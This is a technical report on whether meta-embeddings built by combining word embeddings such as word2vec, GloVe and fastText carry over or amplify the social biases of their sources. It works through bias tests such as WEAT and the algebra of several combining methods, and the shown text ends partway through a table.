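# Do meta-embeddings inherit the social biases of the word embeddings they combine?

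## Word embeddings, their social biases and the question about combining them

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, or list of numbers, so that words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. Before large language models took over much of this work, developers relied on word embeddings to rank documents, judge whether a review is favourable and find similar questions. Software computes the vectors from very large collections of text, using only the words that appear near each word, so the vectors also reflect how people write about women and men, ethnic groups and old people.

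A meta-embedding is a set of word vectors made by combining two or more existing embeddings, called source embeddings. People build meta-embeddings to get better vectors than a single source offers. Since the sources carry social biases, the meta-embedding may carry them too, and they may be weaker, equally strong or stronger than in the sources. Researchers studied this question in 2022.

### Cosine similarity

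The usual way to compare two words is to take the cosine of the angle between their vectors. One multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 when they point the same way. Most published embeddings use about 300 numbers per word, but this invented example uses two. Let "engineer" be (4, 3), "he" be (2, 0) and "she" be (0, 1). The length of "engineer" is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The products of the corresponding numbers in "engineer" and "he" add up to 8, so their similarity is 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.8. For "engineer" and "she", the products add up to 3, so the similarity is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6. Using (1, 0) for "he" would also give 0.8, because the length of a vector doesn't affect the result.

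The difference between the two similarities, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, is an association score. It measures how much more similar a word is to one set of words (male terms, say) than to another (female terms). In this toy embedding, "engineer" is more similar to the male terms by 0.2.

Differences between word vectors also have meaning. Google's *Learning the meaning behind words* (2013), which announced the word2vec toolkit, gave the example that Paris relates to France as Berlin does to Germany. Word2vec learned this pattern from news articles without human supervision. Similarly, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen".

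### word2vec, GloVe and fastText

Most research on bias in word embeddings concerns vectors from three methods: word2vec, GloVe and fastText. word2vec adjusts each word's vector so that it helps to predict the words around it in a text. GloVe (Global Vectors) counts how often each pair of words occurs close together across the whole text, then fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of those counts. fastText predicts words much as word2vec does, but it can also use fragments of spelling, so that "engineer" and "engineering" share part of their vectors. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (Mikolov, Grave and Bojanowski, 2017) presented fastText vectors trained with a set of known tricks that were rarely used together.

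The training texts differ at least as much as the methods. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, examined seven embeddings that anyone can download:

| Method | Training text | Size in tokens (roughly, words) | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 100 billion | 3 million |
| GloVe | Wikipedia and Gigaword (newswire) | 6 billion | 400,000 |
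| GloVe | Twitter | 27 billion | 1.2 million |
| GloVe | Common Crawl (web pages), smaller version | 42 billion | 1.9 million |
| GloVe | Common Crawl, larger version | 840 billion | 2.2 million |
| fastText | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 2 million |
| fastText | Wikipedia, other web text and news | 16 billion | 2 million |

### Social bias in the vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, trace the bias to the training objective. If "mother" and "nurse" often occur together, training moves their vectors closer, so the embedding encodes the stereotype along with the meaning. Raw counts of word pairs would not always show the same bias. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave the expected gender unstated, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male".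 The vectors depend on all the words that surround a word, not only on direct pairings.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a longer paper by the same group, gave the field its standard geometric picture of gender. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction in the space, and every other word has a position along it. A single pair is noisy ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), so the group took ten pairs, including "daughter" and "son", and looked for what their differences had in common. One direction, called the gender direction, explained most of the variation in those differences.

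The group then placed occupations along the line from "she" to "he" in the Google News word2vec embedding. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were towards the male end. Crowd workers in the United States rated how stereotyped each occupation is, and their ratings correlated moderately with the positions (0.51). The workers also judged 150 word pairs that the software had generated as analogies to "she" and "he", with ten workers rating each pair. At least five of the ten saw a stereotype in 29 pairs, such as nurse and surgeon, and at least five judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king. Stereotyped analogies like the one in the paper's title were therefore a sizeable minority of the output.

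Bias can also affect the similarity between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and the group attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction.

The other founding result came from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and tested the same word lists on the larger Common Crawl version of GloVe. *Science* published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The paper reports effect sizes, which are the difference in mean association score between two groups of words, divided by the spread of those scores.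 The largest possible value is 2.

In GloVe embeddings, flower names were more closely associated with pleasant words than insect names were (effect size 1.50), which is harmless. But European American names were also more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). Male names were associated more with career words and female names more with family words (1.81), while male terms were associated more with science and female terms more with the arts (1.24). Similar measurements also reflect facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation word's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation.

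Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that a prejudice differs from other regularities in language only in its harmful consequences, and that no algorithm can therefore remove prejudice without outside knowledge of society. This also applies to methods that combine embeddings to represent meaning more accurately, because nothing in their input distinguishes the link between "nurse" and "hospital" from the link between "nurse" and "she".

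### How far the sources agree

Embeddings built with different methods and texts share much of their bias. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated all their tests on the Google News word2vec vectors and again found large effects. The gender association of occupation words correlated at 0.88 between the two embeddings, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found 0.81 with a different measure. Rozado tested associations with positive and negative words for many social groups and reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the seven embeddings in the table above.

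These correlations leave room for large differences in the strength of bias. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) compared GloVe and fastText vectors, both trained on Common Crawl. Among the 100 most frequent words, 93 leaned male in GloVe and 83 in fastText. Among the 1,000 most frequent, the counts were 774 and 651. Among the 100,000 most frequent, however, 55% leaned male in GloVe and 57% in fastText, so which of the two is more biased depends on how many words are counted.

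Which embeddings are most biased also depends on the kind of bias. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) gives effect sizes for several embeddings from each method. For the association between young people's names and pleasant words, GloVe scored between 0.87 and 1.16 and word2vec close to zero. For European American names and pleasant words, word2vec scored highest, at about 0.6, against about 0.4 for GloVe and fastText. The direction of a bias can also vary between embeddings. Rozado found that most of the seven embeddings link positive words with female terms, while the GloVe vectors from Twitter show no overall lean toward either gender. For several ethnic labels, the direction of the bias differed between embeddings.

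The tests also rank the same embeddings differently. In *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) scored four source embeddings on three tests of gender bias. They found that word2vec tied for the most biased on one test but was the least biased on another, where GloVe was the most biased.

### Why people combine embeddings

Combining embeddings is appealing partly for practical reasons. Bollegala and O'Neill (2022) point out in *A Survey on Word Meta-Embedding Learning* that organisations often release vectors but not the text behind them, because of copyright and licensing. A method that combines the finished vectors needs neither that text nor retraining. It can also cover more words, since a word missing from one source may be present in another, and the vocabularies in the table above range from 400,000 to 3 million entries. Users also don't have to pick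 one embedding in advance, which is hard because the best embedding for one task is often not the best for the next.

In *Learning Meta Word Embeddings by Unsupervised Weighted Concatenation of Source Embeddings*, Bollegala (2022) shows that the best source can depend on the task and that combining sources can improve accuracy. He combined GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, vectors from a word2vec method trained on news, and vectors from an older technique, latent semantic analysis, trained on Amazon reviews. On SimLex, a benchmark that compares cosine similarities with human ratings of how alike two words are, the three sources scored 22.7, 29.9 and 32.6 respectively (correlations times 100), but the news vectors were the best source for labelling parts of speech. Placing the three vectors for each word end to end scored 37.4 on SimLex, and a version that weights each dimension scored 39.1. The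 weighted version also beat every source at labelling parts of speech.

Combining word embeddings does not always improve performance. Bollegala and O'Neill cite a 2021 benchmark by García-Ferrero and colleagues in which no meta-embedding outperformed plain fastText on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

When combining embeddings helps, the survey attributes this to an ensemble effect, in which noise peculiar to one source tends to cancel out and patterns shared by several sources grow stronger. Shared biases could grow stronger in the same way. With correlations of around 0.8 between sources, the tilt of "nurse" towards "she" looks much more like a shared pattern than like noise. A bias that appears in only one source, or that points in opposite directions in two sources, might instead fade. We therefore cannot predict from the ensemble effect alone whether a given bias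 will grow or shrink.

### The question of April 2022 and the three claims in it

Two papers raised the question in April 2022, but neither tested it. In the ethics section of his paper on weighted concatenation, Bollegala asks whether the biases of the source embeddings will be "encoded or amplified" in the combination, and he treats the question as important and still open. In the survey's directions for future work, Bollegala and O'Neill say that no one has yet addressed the concern that a combining method "would also amplify social biases contained in the source embeddings", and they add that deploying biased meta-embeddings would be ethically inappropriate. Kaneko and colleagues, including Bollegala, posted the first direct study in May and reported that combining embeddings amplifies gender bias.

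The words "encoded or amplified" cover three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the meta-embedding shows a social bias on some test, which can be established by testing the meta-embedding alone. Carry-over is the claim that a bias present in the source embeddings is still present in the meta-embedding, so establishing it also requires running the same test, with the same words, on the sources. Researchers have consistently found bias in the sources, so one would expect carry-over unless the combining step prevents it.

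In this report, amplification means that a meta-embedding is more biased than a stated baseline, which may be the average of its sources or the most biased of them. The word has other uses in the literature. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues describe applications that amplify an embedding's bias, as when a search engine ranks John's web page above Mary's.

Whether a meta-embedding appears to amplify bias can depend on the baseline. Suppose the association score between "engineer" and male terms is 0.2 in one source, 0.6 in the other and 0.5 in the meta-embedding. The meta-embedding's score is 0.1, or a quarter, higher than the source average of 0.4, but 0.1 lower than the score of the more biased source. A paper could correctly report either an increase or a decrease. A meta-embedding score of 0.3 would show carry-over without amplification against both baselines, and a score of 0.7 would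 show amplification against both.

Amplification relative to the most biased source is a stronger claim than amplification relative to the average, because any score above the maximum is also above the average, but not vice versa. Each baseline suits a different user. Suppose two sources have bias scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and their meta-embedding scores 0.5. Someone who would otherwise pick a source at random can expect a score of 0.4, so the meta-embedding is a worse choice for them. Someone who now uses the 0.6 source would reduce bias slightly by switching. Someone who now uses the 0.2 source would end up with two and a half times the bias, which neither baseline shows.

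Using the sources' maximum bias score as the baseline is also difficult because the most biased source can change from one test to the next. Kaneko and colleagues compared their meta-embeddings with the sources' mean score, which is easier to exceed.

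## What each combining method does to a biased association

For some simple combining methods, algebra can show whether a word's association score can exceed the mean or the maximum of its scores in the sources, but more elaborate methods require measurement. Researchers designed all of these methods for accuracy and coverage, so most of their effects on bias have to be derived from the formulas. The formulas below come from the papers named, and the calculations about bias are this report's own unless the text credits a paper.

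For a word w, a(w) and b(w) are its vectors in two sources, A and B, and m(w) is its vector in the meta-embedding.

### Concatenation

Concatenation places a word's vectors end to end, so that two vectors of 300 numbers become one of 600:

m(w) = [a(w), b(w)]

The dot product of two words then splits into one part from each source:

m(u) · m(v) = a(u) · a(v) + b(u) · b(v)

Suppose every source vector has length 1. Yin and Schütze (2015), in *Learning Meta-Embeddings by Using Ensembles of Embedding Sets*, scaled their vectors this way so that each source would contribute equally. Both dot products on the right are then cosines, every concatenated vector has length √2, and dividing by √2 × √2 gives

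cos_M(u, v) = ½ [cos_A(u, v) + cos_B(u, v)]

An association score is a difference between average cosines, so concatenating any number of unit-length sources gives a word the exact mean of its source scores. If "engineer" leans towards male terms by 0.10 in source A and 0.40 in source B, it leans by 0.25 in the concatenation. Opposite leanings partly cancel, so scores of 0.30 and −0.10 give 0.10. Plain concatenation therefore carries bias over but can't raise a word's raw association score above that of the most biased source. The effect size can still rise, because it divides by the spread of the scores, which averaging can reduce.

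### Weights, visible and hidden

Developers often multiply each source by a weight to favour the more accurate ones. With weights c_A and c_B on unit-length sources, the cosine becomes

cos_M(u, v) = [c_A² cos_A(u, v) + c_B² cos_B(u, v)] / (c_A² + c_B²)

The weights enter squared because each one multiplies both words in the dot product. A moderate difference in weight thus becomes a large difference in influence:

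| Weight on A (score 0.10) | Weight on B (score 0.40) | Influence of A | Influence of B | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 94% | 6% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6% | 94% | 0.38 |

The combined score still lies between the two source scores, but it can be well above or below their unweighted mean. A paper that compares a weighted concatenation with that mean could therefore report amplified bias just because the more biased source had the larger weight.

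Yin and Schütze combined five sources, giving GloVe and word2vec a weight of 8 and the other three a weight of 1. The cosine depends on the squared weights, 64 and 1, so GloVe and word2vec together supply about 98% (128/131) of every cosine, and the bias of the other three sources hardly matters. Yin and Schütze chose 8 by checking similarities against human ratings of 30 word pairs. *Think Globally, Embed Locally* (Bollegala, Hayashi and Kawarabayashi, 2017) used the same five sources and found that concatenation lost 3 to 10 points without this weighting.

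If the vectors are not scaled to length 1, longer vectors in effect get more weight. *Angular-Based Word Meta-Embedding Learning* (2018) cites an earlier finding that a vector's length is proportional to the word's frequency in the training text. Lengths therefore differ between words as well as between sources, so the averaging rule does not hold.

For an exaggerated example, suppose that "engineer" has cosine 0.6 with both "he" and "she" in source A, and 0.2 with both in source B, so neither source gives it a gender association. Let "engineer" have length 1 in both sources. Let "he" have length 3 in A and 1 in B, and "she" length 1 in A and 3 in B. In the concatenation, the cosine of "engineer" with "he" is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / (√2 × √10) = 0.45. With "she" it is (1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) / (√2 × √10) = 0.27. The difference of 0.18 is a gender association that neither source has. Real lengths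 would rarely differ this neatly, but anyone who measures amplification under concatenation needs to know whether the experimenters normalised the sources. Kaneko and colleagues' formula for concatenation has no normalising step.

### Weights that an algorithm chooses

Bollegala replaces hand-tuned weights with calculated ones, chosen to minimize the pairwise inner product (PIP) loss. A PIP table lists the dot product of every pair of words in an embedding, and the loss is the distance between the meta-embedding's table and that of an ideal meta-embedding. The table for a weighted concatenation is the sum of the source tables, each multiplied by the square of that source's weight.

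Nobody has the ideal embedding, so Bollegala estimates the strength of its patterns from text. He splits a training text into halves, counts which words occur together in each half, and uses the difference to estimate the noise. Patterns that stand out above the noise survive. With the setting he used in his experiments, the best weight for source A is

c_A = √(Σ λᵢμᵢ / Σ μᵢ²)

where the λᵢ are the estimated strengths of the ideal patterns and the μᵢ are those in the source. The paper does analyse a "bias" term, but this is statistical bias, meaning information lost by using too few dimensions. Social bias plays no part in the choice of weights. If writers consistently describe nurses as women, that regularity would appear in both halves of the text and count as signal.

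Bollegala's more accurate variant gives each dimension its own weight, √(λᵢ/μᵢ). This removes the ceiling on the association score, because stretching some dimensions more than others changes the angles between a source's word vectors. In the toy embedding, "engineer" is (4, 3), "he" is (2, 0) and "she" is (0, 1), and the association score is 0.2. Doubling the first dimension relative to the second turns "engineer" into (8, 3) and raises the score to 0.59. Doubling the second dimension instead reverses the association, giving a score of −0.28. Dimension weights could thus amplify, shrink or reverse a bias, so their effect has to be measured.

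### Averaging

Averaging adds a word's source vectors entry by entry and divides by the number of sources:

m(w) = ½ [a(w) + b(w)]

If one source has fewer dimensions, its vectors get extra zeros to make up the difference. The result is more compact than a concatenation, but the operation looks meaningless at first because the tenth number in a GloVe vector has nothing to do with the tenth number in a word2vec vector. Training usually starts from random numbers, and Bollegala and colleagues note that dimensions don't correspond even between two runs of the same method.

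The dot product of two averaged words, leaving out the constant factor of ¼, has four terms:

a(u) · a(v) + b(u) · b(v) + a(u) · b(v) + b(u) · a(v)

The first two are the terms that concatenation produces. The last two, called cross terms, compare a word's vector in one space with another word's vector in an unrelated space.

Coates and Bollegala (2018), in *Frustratingly Easy Meta-Embedding*, explain why averaging works anyway. They compare distances between words. If D_A and D_B are the distances between u and v in the sources, their distance after concatenation is √(D_A² + D_B²). After averaging it is

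½ √(D_A² + D_B² − 2 D_A D_B cos θ)

where θ is the angle between a(u) − a(v) and b(v) − b(u). Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so cos θ should be close to zero. The averaged distances are then half the concatenated ones, and the relative positions of words are the same.

Coates and Bollegala checked this on 200,000 random word pairs for each of three pairs of sources. The mean angles were between 89.4 and 90.2 degrees, with a standard deviation of just over 6 degrees. Averaging GloVe and word2vec also performed about as well as concatenating them, scoring 46.5 against 46.3 on the SimLex similarity benchmark and 73.8 against 75.5 on analogies.

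If the cross terms also vanish for the words in a bias test, averaging unit-length sources gives the same association scores as concatenating them, and the same ceiling applies. But they may not vanish for those words just because random word pairs are nearly perpendicular. The angles between random pairs spread about twice as widely as the 3.3-degree standard deviation expected for independent random directions in 300 dimensions. More importantly, a gender test compares every word with the same few male and female terms, so a chance overlap between the two sources' gender directions affects all the scores together.

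Suppose the two gender directions are equally long, have a cosine of 0.1 with each other, and are the only link between the two spaces. Each cross term then adds a tenth of a source's association score, and the combined score rises from 0.25 to 0.275. A cosine of −0.1 would lower it to 0.225. These errors don't cancel over a long word list, because they shift every stereotyped word the same way, in proportion to its bias. The combined score would exceed the more biased source's 0.40 only if the cosine were above 0.6, which is very unlikely by chance.

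### Averaging after rotation

Some methods align the spaces before averaging them. Jawanpuria and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Geometric Word Meta-Embeddings*, rotate each source so that a word's two vectors point in similar directions. Rotation preserves lengths and angles within a source, so the source's own association scores don't change. But it turns the cross terms between sources from approximate noise into meaningful similarities, which changes how averaging affects a bias.

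Adding aligned vectors can amplify an association that the sources share. Suppose that after alignment each word's vector has a part common to both sources, which makes up 60% of its squared length, and a part specific to its source, which is perpendicular to everything else. If the common parts alone would give "engineer" an association score of 0.40 with male terms, each source has a score of 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. Adding the two vectors doubles the common part but lengthens the specific part only by a factor of √2. The common part then makes up 75% of the squared length, so the score rises to 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, which is a quarter higher than in either source and therefore an amplification relative to both baselines. Adding four such sources would give 0.34. Concatenating any number of them would leave the score at 0.24.

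A bias that exists in only one source weakens, which is the ensemble effect. If the parts unique to source A give "engineer" a score of 0.24 and source B has no such bias, concatenation gives 0.12 and aligned averaging gives 0.075. The similarity between "nurse" and "hospital" rises by the same factor as a shared stereotype, so the mechanism that makes such a meta-embedding more accurate can also make it more biased. How closely real sources follow this model has to be measured.

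Jawanpuria and colleagues also learn a matrix B that stretches the common space. As Bollegala and O'Neill set out the method, training adjusts the rotations R_A and R_B and the matrix B until the similarity between a word's two vectors is close to 1 and the similarity between different words is close to 0. The final vector is

m(w) = ½ [B^½ R_A a(w) + B^½ R_B b(w)]

The training target of 0 applies equally to "nurse" and "she" and to "nurse" and "hospital", so its effect isn't specific to stereotypes. Like dimension weights, the stretching changes association scores unpredictably. Bollegala and O'Neill also describe a method by He and colleagues (2020) that learns orthogonal transformations, such as rotations, for a particular task. Its effect on bias would depend on both that task and the alignment.

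### Compression and global linear projection

Yin and Schütze concatenated five sources into vectors of 950 numbers, then reduced these to 200 with singular value decomposition, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. Discarding dimensions can raise an association score by shortening vectors. For example, if "he" and "she" lie entirely in the dimensions kept, and "engineer" loses 36% of its squared length, its length falls from 1 to 0.8 and a score of 0.20 becomes 0.25. The score falls if the method discards the dimensions that separate "he" from "she", which can happen because the gender direction may not be among the 200 strongest directions of a whole vocabulary.

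Their other main method, called 1TON, works backwards from an unknown meta-embedding. It starts with a random vector m(w) for each word and a matrix for each source. Multiplying m(w) by the matrix P_A should reproduce the word's vector in source A. Training adjusts the vectors and matrices together to reduce the total squared error:

Σ over words of [α_A ‖P_A m(w) − a(w)‖² + α_B ‖P_B m(w) − b(w)‖²]

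plus a small penalty on large entries in the matrices. The factors α weight the sources, and Yin and Schütze again used 8 for GloVe and word2vec. The projection is "global" because every word in a source shares one matrix.

Low error means that the meta-embedding retains what is in the sources, including their social associations, but it doesn't determine the association scores. Doubling one dimension of every m(w) and halving the matching column of each matrix would reproduce the sources exactly as well as before, yet the same stretch moved the toy score for "engineer" from 0.2 to 0.59. The penalty doesn't determine the shape of the space either, because it applies to the matrices and not to the word vectors. The scores will depend partly on the random starting vectors and on when training stops, so a careful measurement would repeat the training several times.

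### Locally linear meta-embedding

Bollegala and colleagues' locally linear method preserves each word's neighbourhood. They had noticed that sources disagree about neighbours: near "bank", GloVe has "credit" and "cash", while an embedding that separates word senses has "river" and "valley". Their method has two steps. It first finds each word's nearest neighbours in each source and calculates weights, summing to 1, with which the neighbours' vectors best reproduce the word's own vector. A word and its neighbour have the same weight in both sources. In the second step the method discards the source vectors and looks for new ones that the same neighbours reproduce as closely as possible:

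minimise Σ over words v of ‖m(v) − Σ w′(v, u) m(u)‖²

where the inner sum runs over the neighbours u of v. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. In their experiments Bollegala and colleagues used 1,200 neighbours per word and produced vectors of 300 numbers.

The second step doesn't use the source cosines, so no formula connects the old association scores with the new ones. The similarity between "engineer" and "he" depends instead on chains of neighbours that link the two words. If "nurse", "receptionist" and "housekeeper" are neighbours in the sources partly because of their gender associations, the method will tend to keep them together.

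The weighting favours biases that the sources share. The adjusted weight w′ is the original weight multiplied by the number of sources in which u is a neighbour of v, so a neighbour common to two sources counts double. Scaling up a whole source doesn't increase its influence, because the method never compares vectors from different sources. A developer therefore can't reduce the influence of a biased source by giving it a smaller weight, as they could with concatenation.

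### Averaged autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that turns its input into a code and then tries to reconstruct the input from the code. Bollegala and O'Neill describe a version by Bao and Bollegala (2018) for combining embeddings. It has an encoder for each source, E_A and E_B, and averages their outputs:

m(w) = [E_A(a(w)) + E_B(b(w))] / ‖E_A(a(w)) + E_B(b(w))‖

Two decoders then reconstruct the source vectors, and training reduces the weighted reconstruction error. The encoders can bend the space as well as rotate and stretch it, so the source scores do not limit how high the combined association score can be.

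The effect on bias depends on what the decoders take as input, and Bollegala and O'Neill's text and formula differ on this. In the text, the decoders reconstruct both sources from the meta-embedding, but in the formula each decoder receives only its own encoder's output. If the formula is right, nothing in training ties the two encoded spaces together, and the cross terms in the average are as arbitrary as in plain averaging. If the text is right, one vector must reconstruct both sources, so training favors a common encoding of what they share. Shared biases might then grow as they do after rotation.

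Kaneko and colleagues note that the method takes only two sources at a time, so to use more, they combined two and then combined the result with the next source. The order can affect the bias. If the encoders left unit-length vectors unchanged and the spaces were perpendicular, the last of four sources would contribute half of each association score, the third a quarter, and the first two an eighth each. Trained encoders may offset or increase this imbalance.

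### Attention weights trained on a task

The methods above need no labelled data, except sometimes to choose weights. Kiela, Wang and Cho (2018), in *Dynamic Meta-Embeddings for Improved Sentence Representations*, instead train the combination as part of a system for a task, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. A learned matrix and offset first bring each source into a common space:

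a′(w) = P_A a(w) + q_A

An attention mechanism then calculates a weight for each source from the projected vector, and the meta-embedding is the weighted sum:

m(w) = α_A(w) a′(w) + α_B(w) b′(w)

The weights differ between words and usually sum to 1 for each word. Kiela and colleagues found that a model with six sources generally gave more weight to GloVe, especially for rare words. The model relied heavily on three sources for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but spread the weight more evenly for closed-class words, which include pronouns. "Engineer" may therefore come mainly from one source while "he" and "she" come from several. As with unequal vector lengths, this mixture could create an association that no source has.

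Training on a task can strengthen the gender information in the combined vectors if gender helps to predict the labels, and may weaken it if gender is irrelevant. Kiela and colleagues also found that the normalisation strategy and the depth of the network significantly changed the weights, so the bias score of one trained model is a poor predictor of another's.

Including a modified source doesn't ensure that the system will favour it. Kiela and colleagues paired each of two original embeddings with a version that other researchers had specialised for a task. The specialised version received a weight of 0.67 in one pair and 0.41 in the other. A system given a debiased embedding and its original could likewise favour either. In another variant, the weights also depend on the rest of the sentence, so a word has no single association score. But in the two-source model that the group inspected,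 only about twenty words had weights that varied.

### Words missing from some sources

Only 35,965 of the 2,788,636 words (1.3%) in Yin and Schütze's five sources have a vector in every source. Common words, including most of those in bias tests, are more likely than rare names or slang to be in all five.

The simplest way to represent a word missing from a source is a vector of zeros, which Kaneko and colleagues use. In a concatenation of unit-length sources, a word present in k out of N sources then has an association score equal to its mean in those k sources, multiplied by √(k/N), assuming that the male and female terms are in all N. A slang word for a profession that scores 0.40 in one source would score 0.28 if it were missing from one other source, and 0.20 if it were missing from three others. The word looks less biased than in its source, but all its similarities to fully covered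 words shrink by the same factor. A system that ranks words by their similarity to the slang word would still put "he" ahead of "she" by the same proportion. Using a random vector of length 1 instead of zeros also lowers the score, to about 0.20 in the two-source case, and adds noise.

Yin and Schütze instead predict the missing vector. One of their methods, MutualLearning, learns a matrix that converts vectors from A into vectors for B, using the words that A and B share. Applying the matrix to a word that only A contains estimates its vector in B. If several sources contain the word, the method averages their predictions. 1TON+, an extension of 1TON, learns the missing vectors and the meta-embedding together. The locally linear method needs no predictions, since it uses neighbours from whichever sources have the word.

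Under all of these methods except the random vector, both the information about a missing word and its bias come only from the sources that contain the word. A matrix learned on shared words will tend to convert a male leaning in A into a male leaning in B, because the shared words include "he", "she" and many other gendered words. If only one source contains a word, combining it with other sources therefore doesn't dilute the word's bias, except artificially through zeros or noise.

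### Reading gender from the vectors

Word vectors can still contain gender information even when their association scores are low. Recoverability is how well a trained classifier can predict a social attribute, such as the gender stereotype of an occupation, from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a word's vector by a trained coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

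On a concatenation, such a classifier can set source B's coefficients to zero and use A alone, or the reverse, so its best possible fit to the training words is at least as good as the best fit on any single source. It may be better if some words' stereotypes are detectable in one source and other words' in another. Bollegala and O'Neill observe that concatenation removes no information covered by the sources, and Kiela and colleagues give the same reason for using it as their baseline. The stereotype is therefore at least as recoverable from the concatenation as from the most revealing source, even though the association score follows the mean of the sources.

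This difference matters when developers have debiased only some of the sources by altering their vectors to weaken unwanted associations. Suppose source A has an association score of 0 for "engineer" and a classifier can do no better than chance on it, while source B still has a score of 0.40 and allows 90% accuracy on the training words. An equal concatenation has an association score of 0.20, and one with weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B has a score of only 0.02. In both cases a classifier can reach at least 90% on the training words, because larger coefficients can offset a small weight on B, so one untreated source is enough to bring back what the developers removed from the others.

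The guarantee covers only the fit to the training words. A classifier trained on four sources of 300 dimensions each has 1,200 coefficients, so it could fit a few hundred labelled words perfectly by exploiting accidental patterns. It could then be less accurate on new words than a classifier trained on one source. Most training procedures also penalise large coefficients, which makes a source with a small weight harder to use.

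Other combining methods offer weaker guarantees or none. Averaging combines two sets of 300 numbers into one, so a classifier can't ignore source B. The coefficients that read gender from A also multiply the numbers from B, which adds noise. After rotation, though, the gender directions of the two sources may line up and make the attribute easier to read. Singular value decomposition can discard the relevant dimensions. With 1TON, a linear classifier can do as well as on any source the matrices reproduce exactly, and roughly as well as on any they reproduce closely. An autoencoder with accurate decoders also retains the information, but extracting it may take a nonlinear classifier. The locally linear method keeps only neighbour weights, so measuring how much gender information survives requires an experiment.

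## How the bias tests work and what averaging does to their scores

Concatenating unit-length sources averages a word's raw association scores, so the result can't exceed the word's score in the most biased source. Bias studies mostly report other figures, though, and some of those can be higher for the combination than for any of its sources.

Kaneko and colleagues applied three bias tests to meta-embeddings: the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the Word Association Test (WAT) and SemBias. Other researchers have used a fourth, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), on a combined embedding. All four are intrinsic tests, meaning they examine the vectors themselves and not a system that uses them. The invented examples and the calculations about averaging are this report's own.

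### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues designed WEAT, and it remains in use: *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applies both WEAT and RNSB to embeddings of emoji. The test needs two groups of target words, such as words for science and for the arts, and two groups of attribute words, such as male and female terms. It has four steps:

1. Compute each target word's association score, here its average cosine similarity to the male terms minus its average similarity to the female terms.
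2. Average the scores within each target group, and subtract one mean from the other.
3. Divide this difference by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores of all the target words. The result is the effect size.
4. Regroup the target words in every possible way into two groups of equal size, and count how often the difference is larger than the original one. That fraction is the p-value.

Suppose that "engineer" and "programmer" score 0.3 and 0.1, while "nurse" and "librarian" score −0.1 and −0.3. The group means are 0.2 and −0.2, so the difference is 0.4. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.224, so the effect size is 0.4 / 0.224 = 1.79. Four words split into two pairs in only six ways, which is too few for a useful p-value. The gender tests have eight words per group, which allows 12,870 splits.

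The spread here is among words, whereas effect sizes in the psychological test that inspired WEAT describe differences between people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the two kinds of effect size have different meanings.

WEAT also compares the two target groups only with each other. Subtracting 0.2 from all four scores in the example would make "programmer" lean female and "nurse" lean more strongly female, but the effect size would still be 1.79. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) make the related point in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* that a large score can come from a strong association in either group, a strong dissociation, or a mixture of these.

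Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that the effect size always lies between −2 and 2. They use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words, as do the examples here. The effect size reaches 2 or −2 only when all the words within each group have the same score. The less the scores vary within the groups, the larger the effect size, even if the distance between the groups stays the same.

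### Why averaging raises the effect size

Write Δ for the difference between the group means, σ for the spread and d = Δ/σ for the effect size. When one concatenates two unit-length sources, A and B, the differences average just as the association scores do:

Δ_M = ½ (Δ_A + Δ_B)

The spread does not. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sources' scores across the target words:

σ_M² = ¼ (σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρ σ_A σ_B)

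Since ρ is at most 1, σ_M is at most the mean of the two source spreads, and it equals that mean only if the sources agree perfectly about which words score higher and by how much in proportion. Dividing one by the other gives, when both differences are positive,

d_M ≥ (Δ_A + Δ_B) / (σ_A + σ_B) = (σ_A d_A + σ_B d_B) / (σ_A + σ_B)

The effect size of the concatenation is therefore at least the mean of the source effect sizes, weighted by their spreads. If both differences are negative, the same holds for the absolute values of the effect sizes.

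In this example the sources agree about the two groups but not about the words within them:

| | Source A | Source B | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| programmer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
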